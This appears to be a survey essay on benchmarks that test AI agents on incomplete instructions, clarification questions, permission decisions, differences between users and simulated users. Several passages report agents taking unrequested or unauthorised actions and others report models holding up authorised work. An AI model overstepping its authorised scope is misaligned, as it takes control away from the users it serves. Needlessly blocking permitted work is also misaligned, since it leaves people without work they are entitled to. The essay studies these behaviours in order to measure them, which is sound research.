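Matsnev had each agent rate how incomplete a request was, from 0 to 1, and ask the user a question when the rating was at least 0.5. Across five models, F1 averaged 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for chores, higher than for two methods that used a single confidence rating. But when half the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks has an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), which is above the shopping average and just below the chores average. F1 doesn't count the times an agent correctly doesn't ask, so evaluators should report how often agents ask questions about complete requests.

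Some deletions are also easier to notice than others. "Put a mug somewhere" obviously lacks a destination, whereas a request for a shirt under $50 seems complete, and some shoppers don't mind about the colour. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete chores but only 11% of the incomplete shopping requests. Nearly three-quarters of its shopping questions concerned requests that Matsnev had left intact. He labelled requests by whether he had deleted something, which an agent can't always tell from the wording.

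Matsnev's tests reveal the full original goal as soon as an agent asks anything about an incomplete request, so they measure whether it asks but not how well. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used underspecified versions of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified to test separately whether coding agents noticed that information was missing, asked targeted questions and used the answers. Allowing interaction improved performance on these problems by up to 74%.

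The details that researchers delete from instructions may differ from those that real users omit. People leave things out because they take them for granted, don't know them or haven't decided, whereas a program deletes whatever fits its rule. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied real omissions before creating artificial ones. Three junior researchers used an AI research agent for two weeks and rewrote their queries when the answers disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query included information missing from the first. In 45% of these cases, the first query lacked limits on scope, such as a period or population; in 37%, it lacked precise technical terms; and in 33%, it lacked preferences about the answer.

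This is better evidence than guesswork, but three researchers can't represent users in general. The logs also contain only the omissions that people noticed and repaired by rewriting their queries.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from complete queries. When they asked GPT-4o to tell the rewritten queries from people's original ones, it was right 58% and 54% of the time in two attempts, little better than chance. The wording was therefore fairly realistic, at least when judged by that model, but the test doesn't show that a person who wrote the complete query would have left out the same detail.

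### What agents do when information is missing

*AM-Bench* tests both models and harnesses, the software that assembles a model's input and carries out its actions. It pairs each of five models with each of four harnesses. Each pair attempted 48 tasks in seven versions, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. One version of each task was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were missing or ambiguous.

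Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete version:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success on the complete version.

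| What was missing | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents often noticed when a goal was missing, because they couldn't proceed without one, but they rarely asked about a missing constraint, because they could finish the job without it. A missing constraint is more dangerous, and the value-of-asking rule doesn't prevent the problem, because the agent applies the rule using its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose success is worth 1, a mistake −2 and asking 0.9. An agent that is 99% sure it has permission will act, because it calculates that acting is worth 0.97.

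The estimates are optimistic because they assume that one question recovers all the missing information. The zero is also harsh if no sensible reader would have suspected the rule, because the loss should then be attributed to the articulation gap, not the agent. Users should state what the agent must not do, since it probably won't ask.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. On tasks with incomplete instructions, switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 points but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. GPT-5.6 Sol and the related model Luna had the highest success of the five models when instructions were complete and the lowest when they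 were incomplete, so a ranking from fully specified tests can be a poor guide for users who write short instructions.

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, ask even less often. Wen and colleagues sorted responses to incomplete queries into those that asked the user, those that stated an assumption and continued, and those that didn't acknowledge a gap. These are the results for 499 ResearchQA queries after they had removed scope, terms and preferences together:

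| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice | Answer score, complete → incomplete query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 → 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 → 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 → 0.33 |

The score measures how well each answer covered what the complete query called for. In one case, the user wanted to know about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues deleted the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Wen and colleagues checked citations only on two other sets of queries, for DR Tulu and GPT-5.4, where removing details did not significantly change the share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims. A user could therefore check every reference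 in a report without realising that the report addressed a different question.

In three of the four kinds of incomplete query, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice anything was missing. Agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the query was especially vague, so this doesn't show that stating them is harmful. The scoring also doesn't count the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see it and correct it.

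*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives more mixed evidence on whether questions help. It tested models on planning puzzles in which a person has several goals, such as particular arrangements of blocks, but the robot's list omits some of them. The models saw the incomplete list and the person's plan, which was based on false beliefs about the starting position. They had to name every goal and no others.

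No model asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about everyday use, because the prompt required an answer in one step. Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions and had another language model, which knew the goals, answer them. Google's Gemma 4 got 42% of block puzzles fully correct, up from 13%. But Alibaba's Qwen3.5 fell from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers. Across all five types of puzzle, the share of its answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 11% to 36%.

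The simulated person's replies explain part of this. The simulated person sometimes listed all the goals, which left the models nothing to infer, and sometimes mixed false statements into otherwise correct answers. The gains therefore overstate how well the models inferred intent, and some of the losses may come from those false statements rather than from the models' questions.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

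These tests mostly concern missing facts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) covers permission, which agents may need even when they have every fact. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

The most informative scenarios come in 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair are designed to differ in one respect: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the agent can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." In one version, the agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. In the other, it proposes deleting the thumbnail permanently.

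Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and ten models judged each one five times. An obvious way to score a model is by how often it matches the students' majority label. To test that score, Pochampally wrote a simple rule after seeing the scenarios. Under the rule, the agent asks for a fact if the text contains certain phrases, asks for permission if the text contains a risky word outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the students' label 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them.

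A real model can have the same weakness. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement with people's answers, 73.4%, but raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this. An agent that treats minor and serious mistakes alike can't be weighing the value of asking a question, however often its answers match people's.

The students are also an uncertain standard. They were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, and each agreed with the other two on 74% to 80% of scenarios. The best models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The students and models differed most over unrequested actions. In one pair of scenarios, an agent proposes the same calendar change, but the user has asked it either to "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or only to review the calendar for conflicts. In pairs like this, models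 chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't requested the action. The share of student votes for acting fell by only 28 points, from 80.6% to 52.8%.

The format of the prompt also affected how often models acted. When Pochampally gave the models the same decisions in five equivalent formats, the share of decisions on which a model acted varied by as little as 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and as much as 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

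In 13 of the 24 matched pairs about stakes and reversibility, something besides those factors also changed, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding these flawed pairs reduced the estimated effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol from 41.7 to 12.0 points. An agent can also respond to a change and still make the wrong decision, so evaluators need to measure both whether it responds and whether its decisions are right.

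### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks. The models received the instruction and a set of simulated tools instead of a proposed action to judge, and one of the tools let them ask the user a question. All ten models asked less often than they had chosen to when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user in 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%.

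Several things changed at once, so the experiment can't establish why. A model that sees "ask for permission" on a menu is reminded that permission might matter, whereas the task instructions never mentioned it. A model that plans its own action may also choose a safer one that needs no approval. Safer choices can't explain every case, because models called the originally proposed tool in 60% to 84% of tasks, and human reviewers estimated that about 95% of those calls carried out the intended action. Showing the proposed action in some tasks and mentioning permission in others would help separate the explanations.

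Three of the models applied written permission policies with 97% to 100% accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on harmless coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code never went beyond what the user had authorised when it was given a statement of those limits, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without the statement. A benchmark that spells out the limits therefore measures whether an agent obeys written rules, and may miss how it behaves for users who don't write any.

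An agent that asks a question may get an answer that doesn't help. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to 227 questions from the models. When the question only asked for permission, the models went ahead 97.5% of the time. The rate fell to 75.0% when the question also asked for information. It was 33.3% for questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "now or tomorrow?"

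### Needless questions and unauthorised actions

An agent can stop when the user would have wanted it to continue, or continue when she would have wanted it to stop. Pochampally counts these errors separately, using the majority judgment of the students as the reference.

| Model | Agreement across all four responses | Acted when the students would not | Did not act when the students would |
|---|---|---|---|
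| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Most of these models erred more towards acting, but other tests have found the opposite. In SteerBench-Work, which Pochampally cites, models judging proposed actions held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. The balance evidently depends on the scenarios, so neither result shows that agents in general are too quick to act or too cautious.

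Tests of authorised scope usually count only unauthorised actions, and they differ in how they establish what the user authorised. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gives agents security tasks whose goals they can reach only by leaving the permitted scope. It then runs the same tasks without a stated scope to check that the agents were capable of reaching those goals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 serve the user's stated goals and seven go beyond them. The seven include unrequested acts, such as phoning the airport, and unrequested uses of data, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. Reading data doesn't change the final state, so a program that checks only that state would miss it.

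A test that counts only overreach rewards an agent for constantly asking, and systems that interrupt more seem to overreach less. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers Qu and colleagues' roughly 7,500 runs, reports that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took substantially fewer unrequested actions than more permissive products such as Claude Code. Those figures don't include the burden of the extra interruptions. Developers face the same trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that had become better at finishing tasks but did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

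Multiplying the rate of each error by the harm it does shows which model suits a user better. On Pochampally's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol would be a better choice than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only if a needless stop were more than about four times as bad for the user as an unwanted action. That could be true for someone sorting photographs that she has backed up, but it is unlikely to be true for someone whose agent can delete the only copies. These error rates also come from the models' judgements rather than their actions. Flash-Lite's caution nearly disappeared when it had to carry out tasks itself, so anyone choosing between the two should measure both errors while the agents are acting.

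## The same request from different people

Suppose two people tell the same agent to "book the cheapest flight" to the same city. One has a single airline account and a valid card. The other has three accounts, two of them in an old surname, and a saved card that expired last month. The agent may succeed for one and fail for the other, even though they want the same thing and use the same words. Two people might also want the same flight and have the same accounts, but one asks in five words and the other in fifty.

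These cases need different experiments. Researchers test whether a user's circumstances matter by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the context around it. To test whether differences in people's instructions matter, they give everyone the same goal and let them write their own instructions.

### One instruction on ten phones

Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, kept the instruction fixed. They tested phone agents, which look at screenshots and then tap, type or scroll. They wanted to measure cross-user reliability, or how consistently an agent completes the same request for different users. Their system, PAIR, fills ten simulated apps, including Reddit, Spotify, WeChat and Maps, with content that suits a user profile:

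1. It takes the person's interests from the profile and keeps those that are relevant to the app.
2. It scores every item that could appear in the app. An item that directly matches an interest scores 1. For the rest, a neural network measures how close the item's meaning is to the nearest interest.
3. It puts the highest-scoring items into the app, adds some items that every user gets, and shuffles the list. Most lists contain 20 items.

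On Reddit, a keen gardener sees gardening posts and a football fan sees football posts, but both see the same buttons and menus.

Park and colleagues wrote 30 tasks, three for each app, such as opening a post or adding a song to a new playlist. Each task has four versions, because the target can be common or personal and the instruction can be explicit or implicit. A common target is an item that every user has, and a personal target comes from that user's own content. An explicit instruction names the target by its label, such as the post "Looking for interesting flowers for a fashion project!" An implicit instruction describes the same post as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". With ten profiles, this makes 1,200 tests for each agent.

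Six agents built on openly available models completed 50.0% of the tests on average.

| Tests | Average success |
|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | 59.3% |
| Implicit instructions | 40.7% |
| Common targets | 53.5% |
| Personal targets | 46.6% |
| Profile with the best results | 53.1% |
| Profile with the worst results | 43.8% |

The difference between explicit and implicit instructions is statistically significant, but the difference between common and personal targets is not (p = 0.064).

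Park and colleagues also report how often an agent succeeded for everyone:

all-success rate = task versions completed for every user ÷ all task versions

Each agent attempted 120 task versions with all ten profiles. The agents' all-success rates ranged from 16.7% to 25.8% and averaged 21%. AutoGLM-Phone had the highest average success rate but came fourth on this measure.

### How much of the spread is chance

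The 9.3-point gap between the best and worst profiles depends partly on how many people are in the study, because each extra person is another chance for an unusually high or low result. If users' averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gap would be 2.3 points with two users, 6.2 with ten and 10 with a hundred. A study with more profiles would probably have found a larger gap even if agents treated people just as equally.

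Luck alone can also produce a gap. Each profile's average comes from 720 runs, 120 for each of the six agents. If every run were a fair coin toss, the best and worst of ten profiles would differ by 5.7 points on average, and by more than 8.3 points about one time in 20. The observed gap is larger than luck would usually produce, but the result differs between the two kinds of target.

| Target | Gap between best and worst profile | Expected gap if runs were coin tosses |
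|---|---|---|
| Common | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Personal | 13.6 points | 8.1 points |
| Both | 9.3 points | 5.7 points |

Every user sends the same words about the same item only with common targets, and there the gap is no larger than coin tosses would produce. The coin-toss comparison slightly overstates the gap expected by chance, because agents always pass some tasks and always fail others. If that were true of 40% of the task versions, the expected gap would fall to 6.3 points, still close to the 6.9 observed.

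The gap for personal targets is harder to attribute to chance, but in those tests the request changes along with the user. A profile could score badly because the items chosen for it have confusingly similar titles or vague descriptions. The six agents also faced the same screens, so a single awkward item could lower a profile's score with all of them. This makes a large gap more likely than it would be if the agents' results were independent.

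The all-success rate has a similar problem. It works like pass^k, with different users in place of repeated runs, so it cannot rise as users are added. For example, an agent might always complete 20% of task versions, always fail another 20%, and have a 50% chance of completing each of the rest, whoever the user is. Its average success rate would be 50%.

| Number of users | Expected all-success rate |
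|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 20% |

With ten users, this agent's results would nearly match the averages Park and colleagues found, even though the agent treats everyone the same. An all-success rate shows a developer how many tasks work for everybody, but it isn't evidence that the remaining tasks fail because of who the user is.

Repeated runs would normally help to settle this, but Park and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time. Repeating an identical test would therefore probably give much the same result, so the differences between profiles probably come from what was on the screen. That includes details that have little to do with the person. Because PAIR shuffles its lists, the same common item could be near the top for one profile and out of sight for another. Agents also picked the wrong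 item more often before the target had appeared on screen than afterwards. A user's bad result might come from an unlucky shuffle and disappear the next day, when her feed is in a different order.

A better test would give each profile several shuffles and several selections of content that suit the same interests. If success varied more between people than between one person's own screens, that would show that the user affects success. The test would also use real phones, because PAIR's profiles are synthetic and their apps contain neat lists of 20 items, without the duplicate contacts and half-finished drafts that people accumulate.

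### Where the agents went wrong

Park and colleagues divided the tasks into steps and compared how often agents completed steps on screens that look the same for everyone and on screens whose content depends on the user. The completion rate was on average 12 percentage points lower for the user-dependent steps. For personal targets, the difference was 14.4 points.

Personal content may not have caused the whole difference. Many steps on shared screens involve tapping a fixed button, such as the one that opens the music library, whereas many user-dependent steps involve finding one item in a list. Finding one song among 20 might be just as hard if everyone had the same 20 songs. The larger difference for personal targets is more informative, because a gardener's feed contains many posts that resemble the one she wants. In one run, an agent opened a post with a similar title before the right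 one had scrolled into view, even though the instruction gave the exact title.

Recordings of 83 people using their own phones provide some evidence from outside the simulation. When Park and colleagues had the six agents predict each person's next action, success was 4.9 points lower on stretches of screen that contained text unique to one user. In one example, a user wanted to check an order's delivery status, and the agent chose the shop's name instead of the button to track the package. The recordings can't isolate the effect of the user, because the tasks, apps and lengths of the stretches also differed.

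Training can raise an agent's average success rate without making it more consistent. Park and colleagues first trained one agent on successful demonstrations, which raised its average success rate from 47.5% to 55.1% but lowered its all-success rate from 22.5% to 20.0%. They then rewarded it for completing user-dependent steps, comparing its attempts in different users' apps. Its average success rate rose to 64.5% and its all-success rate to 27.5%. They treat this result as exploratory because they chose the training tasks partly based on earlier results from the ten test profiles.

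### Simulated experts and novices

The users in PAIR have different things on their phones, but they all talk the same way. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) varies how much the user volunteers. In its framework, TED, a language model plays the user from separate descriptions of the task and the person. The expert understands the system and gives complete, precise information at each step. The non-expert is casual and vague, always leaves something out, and gives details only when the agent asks. Neither description of the person mentions a particular task, so researchers can reuse both with other tasks. In τ-bench, Mei Davis's sadness and brevity are part of her task, so researchers can't tell how much they affect the result.

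Chong and colleagues grade each conversation against grading notes, which are short statements of what the agent must do or say, such as "Agent should enable Wifi." A model judge reads the record of the run and decides several times whether the agent met each note, and the majority verdict counts. Progress is the share of notes met. Two further measures take account of speed:

progress per turn = final progress ÷ number of turns taken to reach it

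area under the curve = average progress over the maximum length of the conversation

In one airline task with an expert user, an agent running on the model Mistral Nemo met every note in the first turn and scored 1 on both measures. GPT-4o-mini needed a second turn, so its progress per turn was 0.5, but the area under its curve was still 0.98 because the conversation could have lasted 15 turns.

Chong and colleagues ran each airline task 20 times and each task from ToolSandbox, a benchmark that covers messaging, reminders and similar jobs, eight times. These are the averages across six models:

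| Measure | Easy airline tasks, expert → non-expert | ToolSandbox, expert → non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in an average run | 0.81 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.82 |
| Tasks completed at least once | 97% → 90% | 91% → 90% |
| Area under the curve, best run | 0.95 → 0.79 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| Progress per turn, best run | 0.67 → 0.47 | 0.86 → 0.73 |

The two speed measures fell for every model on both sets of tasks, but this is partly built into the test, because a simulated user who withholds details until the agent asks will need more turns, however good the agent is. Progress in an average run is a fairer measure, because an agent that asks the right questions can still reach 1. By this measure, the loss was small in ToolSandbox but varied widely between models on the airline tasks, where GPT-5 made the same average progress with both users (0.92) and GPT-4o did better with the non-expert (0.86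 versus 0.79). Mistral Nemo's average fell from 0.87 with the expert to 0.49 with the non-expert. A company that tested only with experts would therefore prefer Mistral Nemo to GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o did much better with non-experts.

The reversal is based on very few tasks. Completion rates on the easy airline tasks are all multiples of 20%, which suggests there were only five. Running each task 20 times reduces the effect of luck on the results but doesn't show what would happen with other tasks.

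Measures based on the best run, like pass@k, can also hide many failures. Under the tasks' original scoring, GPT-4.1 completed every easy airline task in at least one of 20 runs, but it completed only 20% of them in all 20.

The area under the curve can also penalise an agent for being careful. On one reminder task with a non-expert, Mistral Nemo used its tools immediately and then asked for clarification, while GPT-5 asked first. Both scored the same on progress per turn, but Mistral Nemo's area under the curve was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61. If the tools had sent a payment instead of searching for a reminder, most users would probably have preferred to be asked first.

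Improving the agent can remove some of the difference between users. Chong and colleagues had a language model identify the agents' common errors, edited the results by hand and added them to the agents' instructions. On ToolSandbox, GPT-4.1's progress per turn rose from 0.84 to 0.91 with the expert user and from 0.73 to 0.83 with the non-expert, which narrowed the gap from 0.11 to 0.08.

Both simulated users know the same facts and differ only in how readily they share them. A real novice may not know her fare class when the agent asks for it. The two descriptions don't vary dialect either, though dialect also seems to affect results on τ-bench. The judge sees only a record of the run, so it can miss a failed booking if the record doesn't show the failure.

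### People who instruct agents to bargain

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave people the same goal and let them write their own instructions. Each participant wrote one prompt for an agent that would buy a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would sell it. If the agents didn't agree on a price, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal at any price in between split the $4,000 difference between them. At $19,500, for example, the buyer would be $2,500 better off than without a deal, and the seller $1,500 better off.

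Participants earned a bonus based on how much their two agents gained. They saw examples of good and bad prompts and could test their own as often as they liked. People in a separate group bargained with each other directly, under the same terms.

Imas and colleagues then paired the agents with many counterparties. A buyer who gains $3,000 in one negotiation may have faced an unusually weak seller, so a single result is little evidence of how good her prompt is. If her agent does well against the same range of sellers that other buyers faced, her prompt is probably part of the reason.

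Agents running on the same model, with the same goal, reached deals that were at least as spread out as those in the human negotiations. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that 299 people wrote prompts, 304 bargained directly, and the variance was 16.5% higher with agents. eLLMo sells simulated buyers and has a commercial interest in the finding, so these figures need checking against the study's own data. Even if they are right, a 16.5% higher variance means a standard deviation only about 8% higher, so it is safer to conclude just that delegation didn't make outcomes more alike.

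The distribution of results changed more in shape than in spread. According to eLLMo, people bargaining directly split the $4,000 equally in about 35% of deals, compared with 14% of deals between agents. A person may feel awkward about demanding $3,500 from someone else, but an agent won't be reluctant unless its prompt or training makes it so.

Most of the variation was linked to the people who wrote the prompts. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk Imas gave in January, puts this share at 73%. In the slides, Imas attributes about 17% to characteristics the researchers measured and 63% to embeddings of the prompts, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. These shares shouldn't be added together because they overlap. For example, a cautious person may write a cautious prompt, and the same caution then counts toward both.

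It's unclear whether the 73% reflects lasting traits of the participants or just the ideas they had that day, because each person wrote only one buyer's prompt and one seller's prompt. Asking people to write new prompts a week later would help distinguish the two. The 17% is better evidence that people themselves differ, although some of it could be noise. With 299 participants, 20 irrelevant traits would be expected to explain about 7% of the differences between people by chance.

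Users' characteristics, including gender and personality, predicted the outcomes even though the agents were never told about them. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in human negotiations. eLLMo reports that women selling the car did worse than men when they bargained directly, but that women's selling agents did better than men's. Using human negotiations to predict which users would do worse would therefore have identified the wrong group.

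Changing the model made little difference to the results, according to Imas's slides. By contrast, in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, about half of the improvement came from using a better image generator with the same prompts. Bargaining may be different because giving both sides a better model can't increase the $4,000. Bronevetsky's notes suggest that differences between users may shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate.

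### Machine fluency and specification hazard

Imas and colleagues found that machine fluency, the ability to instruct an agent effectively, varied considerably and that people's characteristics predicted part of the variation. eLLMo instead describes machine fluency as the variation that the measured characteristics don't explain. That would be a poor measure of skill, because the unexplained variation also includes the effects of luck, effort and everything else nobody recorded.

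Everyone in the car experiment had the same goal, so differences in taste can't explain the results. But the design doesn't separate skill at instructing an agent from skill at bargaining, because Imas and colleagues asked participants for a "strategic playbook" that told the agent how to negotiate. A participant who told her selling agent to open at $19,000 may have communicated her strategy perfectly but chosen a bad one.

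A useful baseline would be an agent given only the goal and the terms. If it did better than most people's agents, many participants would have been better off writing less. Researchers could also ask experienced negotiators to improve only the writing in people's prompts, or to change only the strategy, and see which makes more difference.

People can also learn what works against other agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports an international competition in which participants designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan describes its practice round, in which agents haggled over a used lamp, and reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones. Someone who wrote clearly but assumed that warmth makes no difference to an AI agent would probably have written a worse prompt.

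Surplus is also an awkward measure of fluency because one side's gain is the other's loss. If every participant learned to write better prompts, agents might reach a deal more often, but the average share of a completed deal would still be $2,000. Surplus can show which people are more fluent than others, but not whether people in general are getting better at instructing agents. A task with a fixed target, like the pictures that Jahani and colleagues used, can measure that.

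Imas and colleagues describe a related risk, specification hazard. A prompt is an incomplete contract, and the user can't see what objective the model will follow where the prompt gives no instruction. Economists usually worry about moral hazard, in which a delegate knows what the principal wants but puts in too little effort, and they try to solve it with better incentives. A bonus won't motivate a language model in the same way, so the user has to rely on the wording of her prompt and the model's training. In eLLMo's example, a seller writes "get the best deal possible" and the agent treats this as a reason to avoid conflict or finish quickly.

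Specification hazard can involve an articulation gap or an interpretation gap. Here the seller's aim was fairly obvious, so an agent that gives up money to avoid an argument has an interpretation gap. A better model could close that gap even if the seller's instructions stayed the same.

### Lay people using medical assistants

A randomised study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found a large difference between what language models can do alone and what people achieve with them. The study tested chat assistants, which give advice but don't act on it. The researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

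When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Incomplete messages account for only part of the difference. A participant could describe every symptom and still overlook or disbelieve the right answer in the reply. Whether the user notices and believes the answer might matter less with an agent that books an appointment itself, but the agent would still be acting on whatever the user had told it.

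The participants acted out ten written scenarios rather than describing their own symptoms. Someone in pain may remember details she would miss in a written case, or be too frightened to describe them well. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study gives good reason to test medical assistants with real people, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems or to agents.

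### Separating wording, facts and surroundings

Wording has the clearest separate effect in these experiments. In PAIR, replacing a target's label with a description lowered success by 18.6 points, twice the gap between the best and worst profiles, while the target and the screen stayed the same. Some of the loss is an articulation gap, because Park and colleagues did not rule out descriptions that fit more than one item. The prompts also seem to explain the differences in outcomes in the bargaining study, since everyone had the same facts, goal and model, but there "wording" includes the strategy.

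TED tests the effect of facts that the user has but doesn't volunteer. How much these omissions hurt performance depends heavily on the agent, as the contrast between GPT-5 and Mistral Nemo suggests. The medical study probably includes losses of this kind too, but it can't separate them from losses caused by participants misreading the answers.

There is weaker evidence that a user's surroundings matter on their own. For common targets in PAIR, the differences between profiles were no larger than chance could produce, and for personal targets the request changed along with the profile. These results don't rule out an effect of surroundings, because PAIR's profiles vary people's interests rather than obstacles such as an expired card, which will stop a purchase however well the user phrases her request.

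Exchanging the parts would separate them more cleanly. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same goal, and researchers run each person's instruction in both people's accounts, with these invented results:

| Instruction | Success in Ana's account | Success in Ben's account |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 80% | 70% |
| Ben's | 50% | 40% |

The agent's success rate is 30 points higher with Ana's instruction than with Ben's in either account, and 10 points higher in Ana's account than in Ben's with either instruction. The researchers could then add the missing facts to Ben's instruction without otherwise changing it. If success in his account rose from 40% to 65%, missing facts would explain 25 of the 30 points, and phrasing the other five. Repeating each combination several times would show whether differences of this size are larger than the agent's ordinary variation between runs.

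## Simulated users as substitutes for people

Testing Ana's and Ben's instructions in both accounts means running four combinations several times each. Most researchers can't afford to pay hundreds of people to do this for every new agent, so many tests have a language model play the user instead. Whether a simulated user is good enough depends on the purpose of the test. A model that behaves unlike any real customer can still expose a faulty refund tool, but it may give a poor estimate of how many customers would get their refunds.

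### How a simulated user works

The simulator receives a private brief that the agent never sees. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, describe the version in τ-bench and its successors, where the brief contains a persona, a goal, and what the user does and doesn't know. A test then runs as follows:

1. The simulator writes an opening message based on its brief.
2. The agent replies, asks a question or uses its tools.
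3. The simulator reads the conversation so far and answers in character. Standing rules tell it to wait until the agent asks for a detail before giving it, and not to invent details that the brief lacks.
4. The simulator ends the conversation when it considers the goal met, and a program or model judge grades the result.

The brief for the traveller who hates long layovers might say that she wants the cheapest flight with a layover under two hours but mentions layovers only when asked. An agent that doesn't ask will book the flight with the eleven-hour layover and fail.

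Simulators are cheap to run, and the seven that Jain and Sandhu tested cost between 0.6 and 18 cents per conversation. They also make it practical to repeat a test, which matters because both the agent and the user can behave differently each time. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) explain in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* that writing more tasks instead is not easy, because each task needs its own matching database entries, policies and correct result.

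Nakash and colleagues also save a conversation partway through, have the simulator give a different reply, and let the agent continue from there, which would be impossible with people. With 12 conversations per task, they found 16.2 failures this way for every 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) the agent produced, compared with 13.6 when every conversation started from the beginning.

### When the simulator breaks its own rules

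Jain and Sandhu tested how much the choice of simulator matters by keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent and having seven models play the user in 375 customer service tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4%, with GPT-5.4-mini as the user, to 79.6%. The next lowest result was 72.0%, so GPT-5.4-mini accounts for half of that range. The study ran each task only once with each simulator, so some of the remaining difference may be due to chance.

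They also had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether each simulator followed its brief. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken at least one rule. Most often it gave information too early. In one phone support task, for example, the simulator opened with a name and phone number before the agent asked for either.

When the simulator gave information early, the agent's success rate changed little, falling by 4.3 percentage points on average. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions when the simulator disclosed too much. A simulator that volunteers everything shrinks the articulation gap, so an agent can pass without showing that it would have found out what a less forthcoming user wanted.

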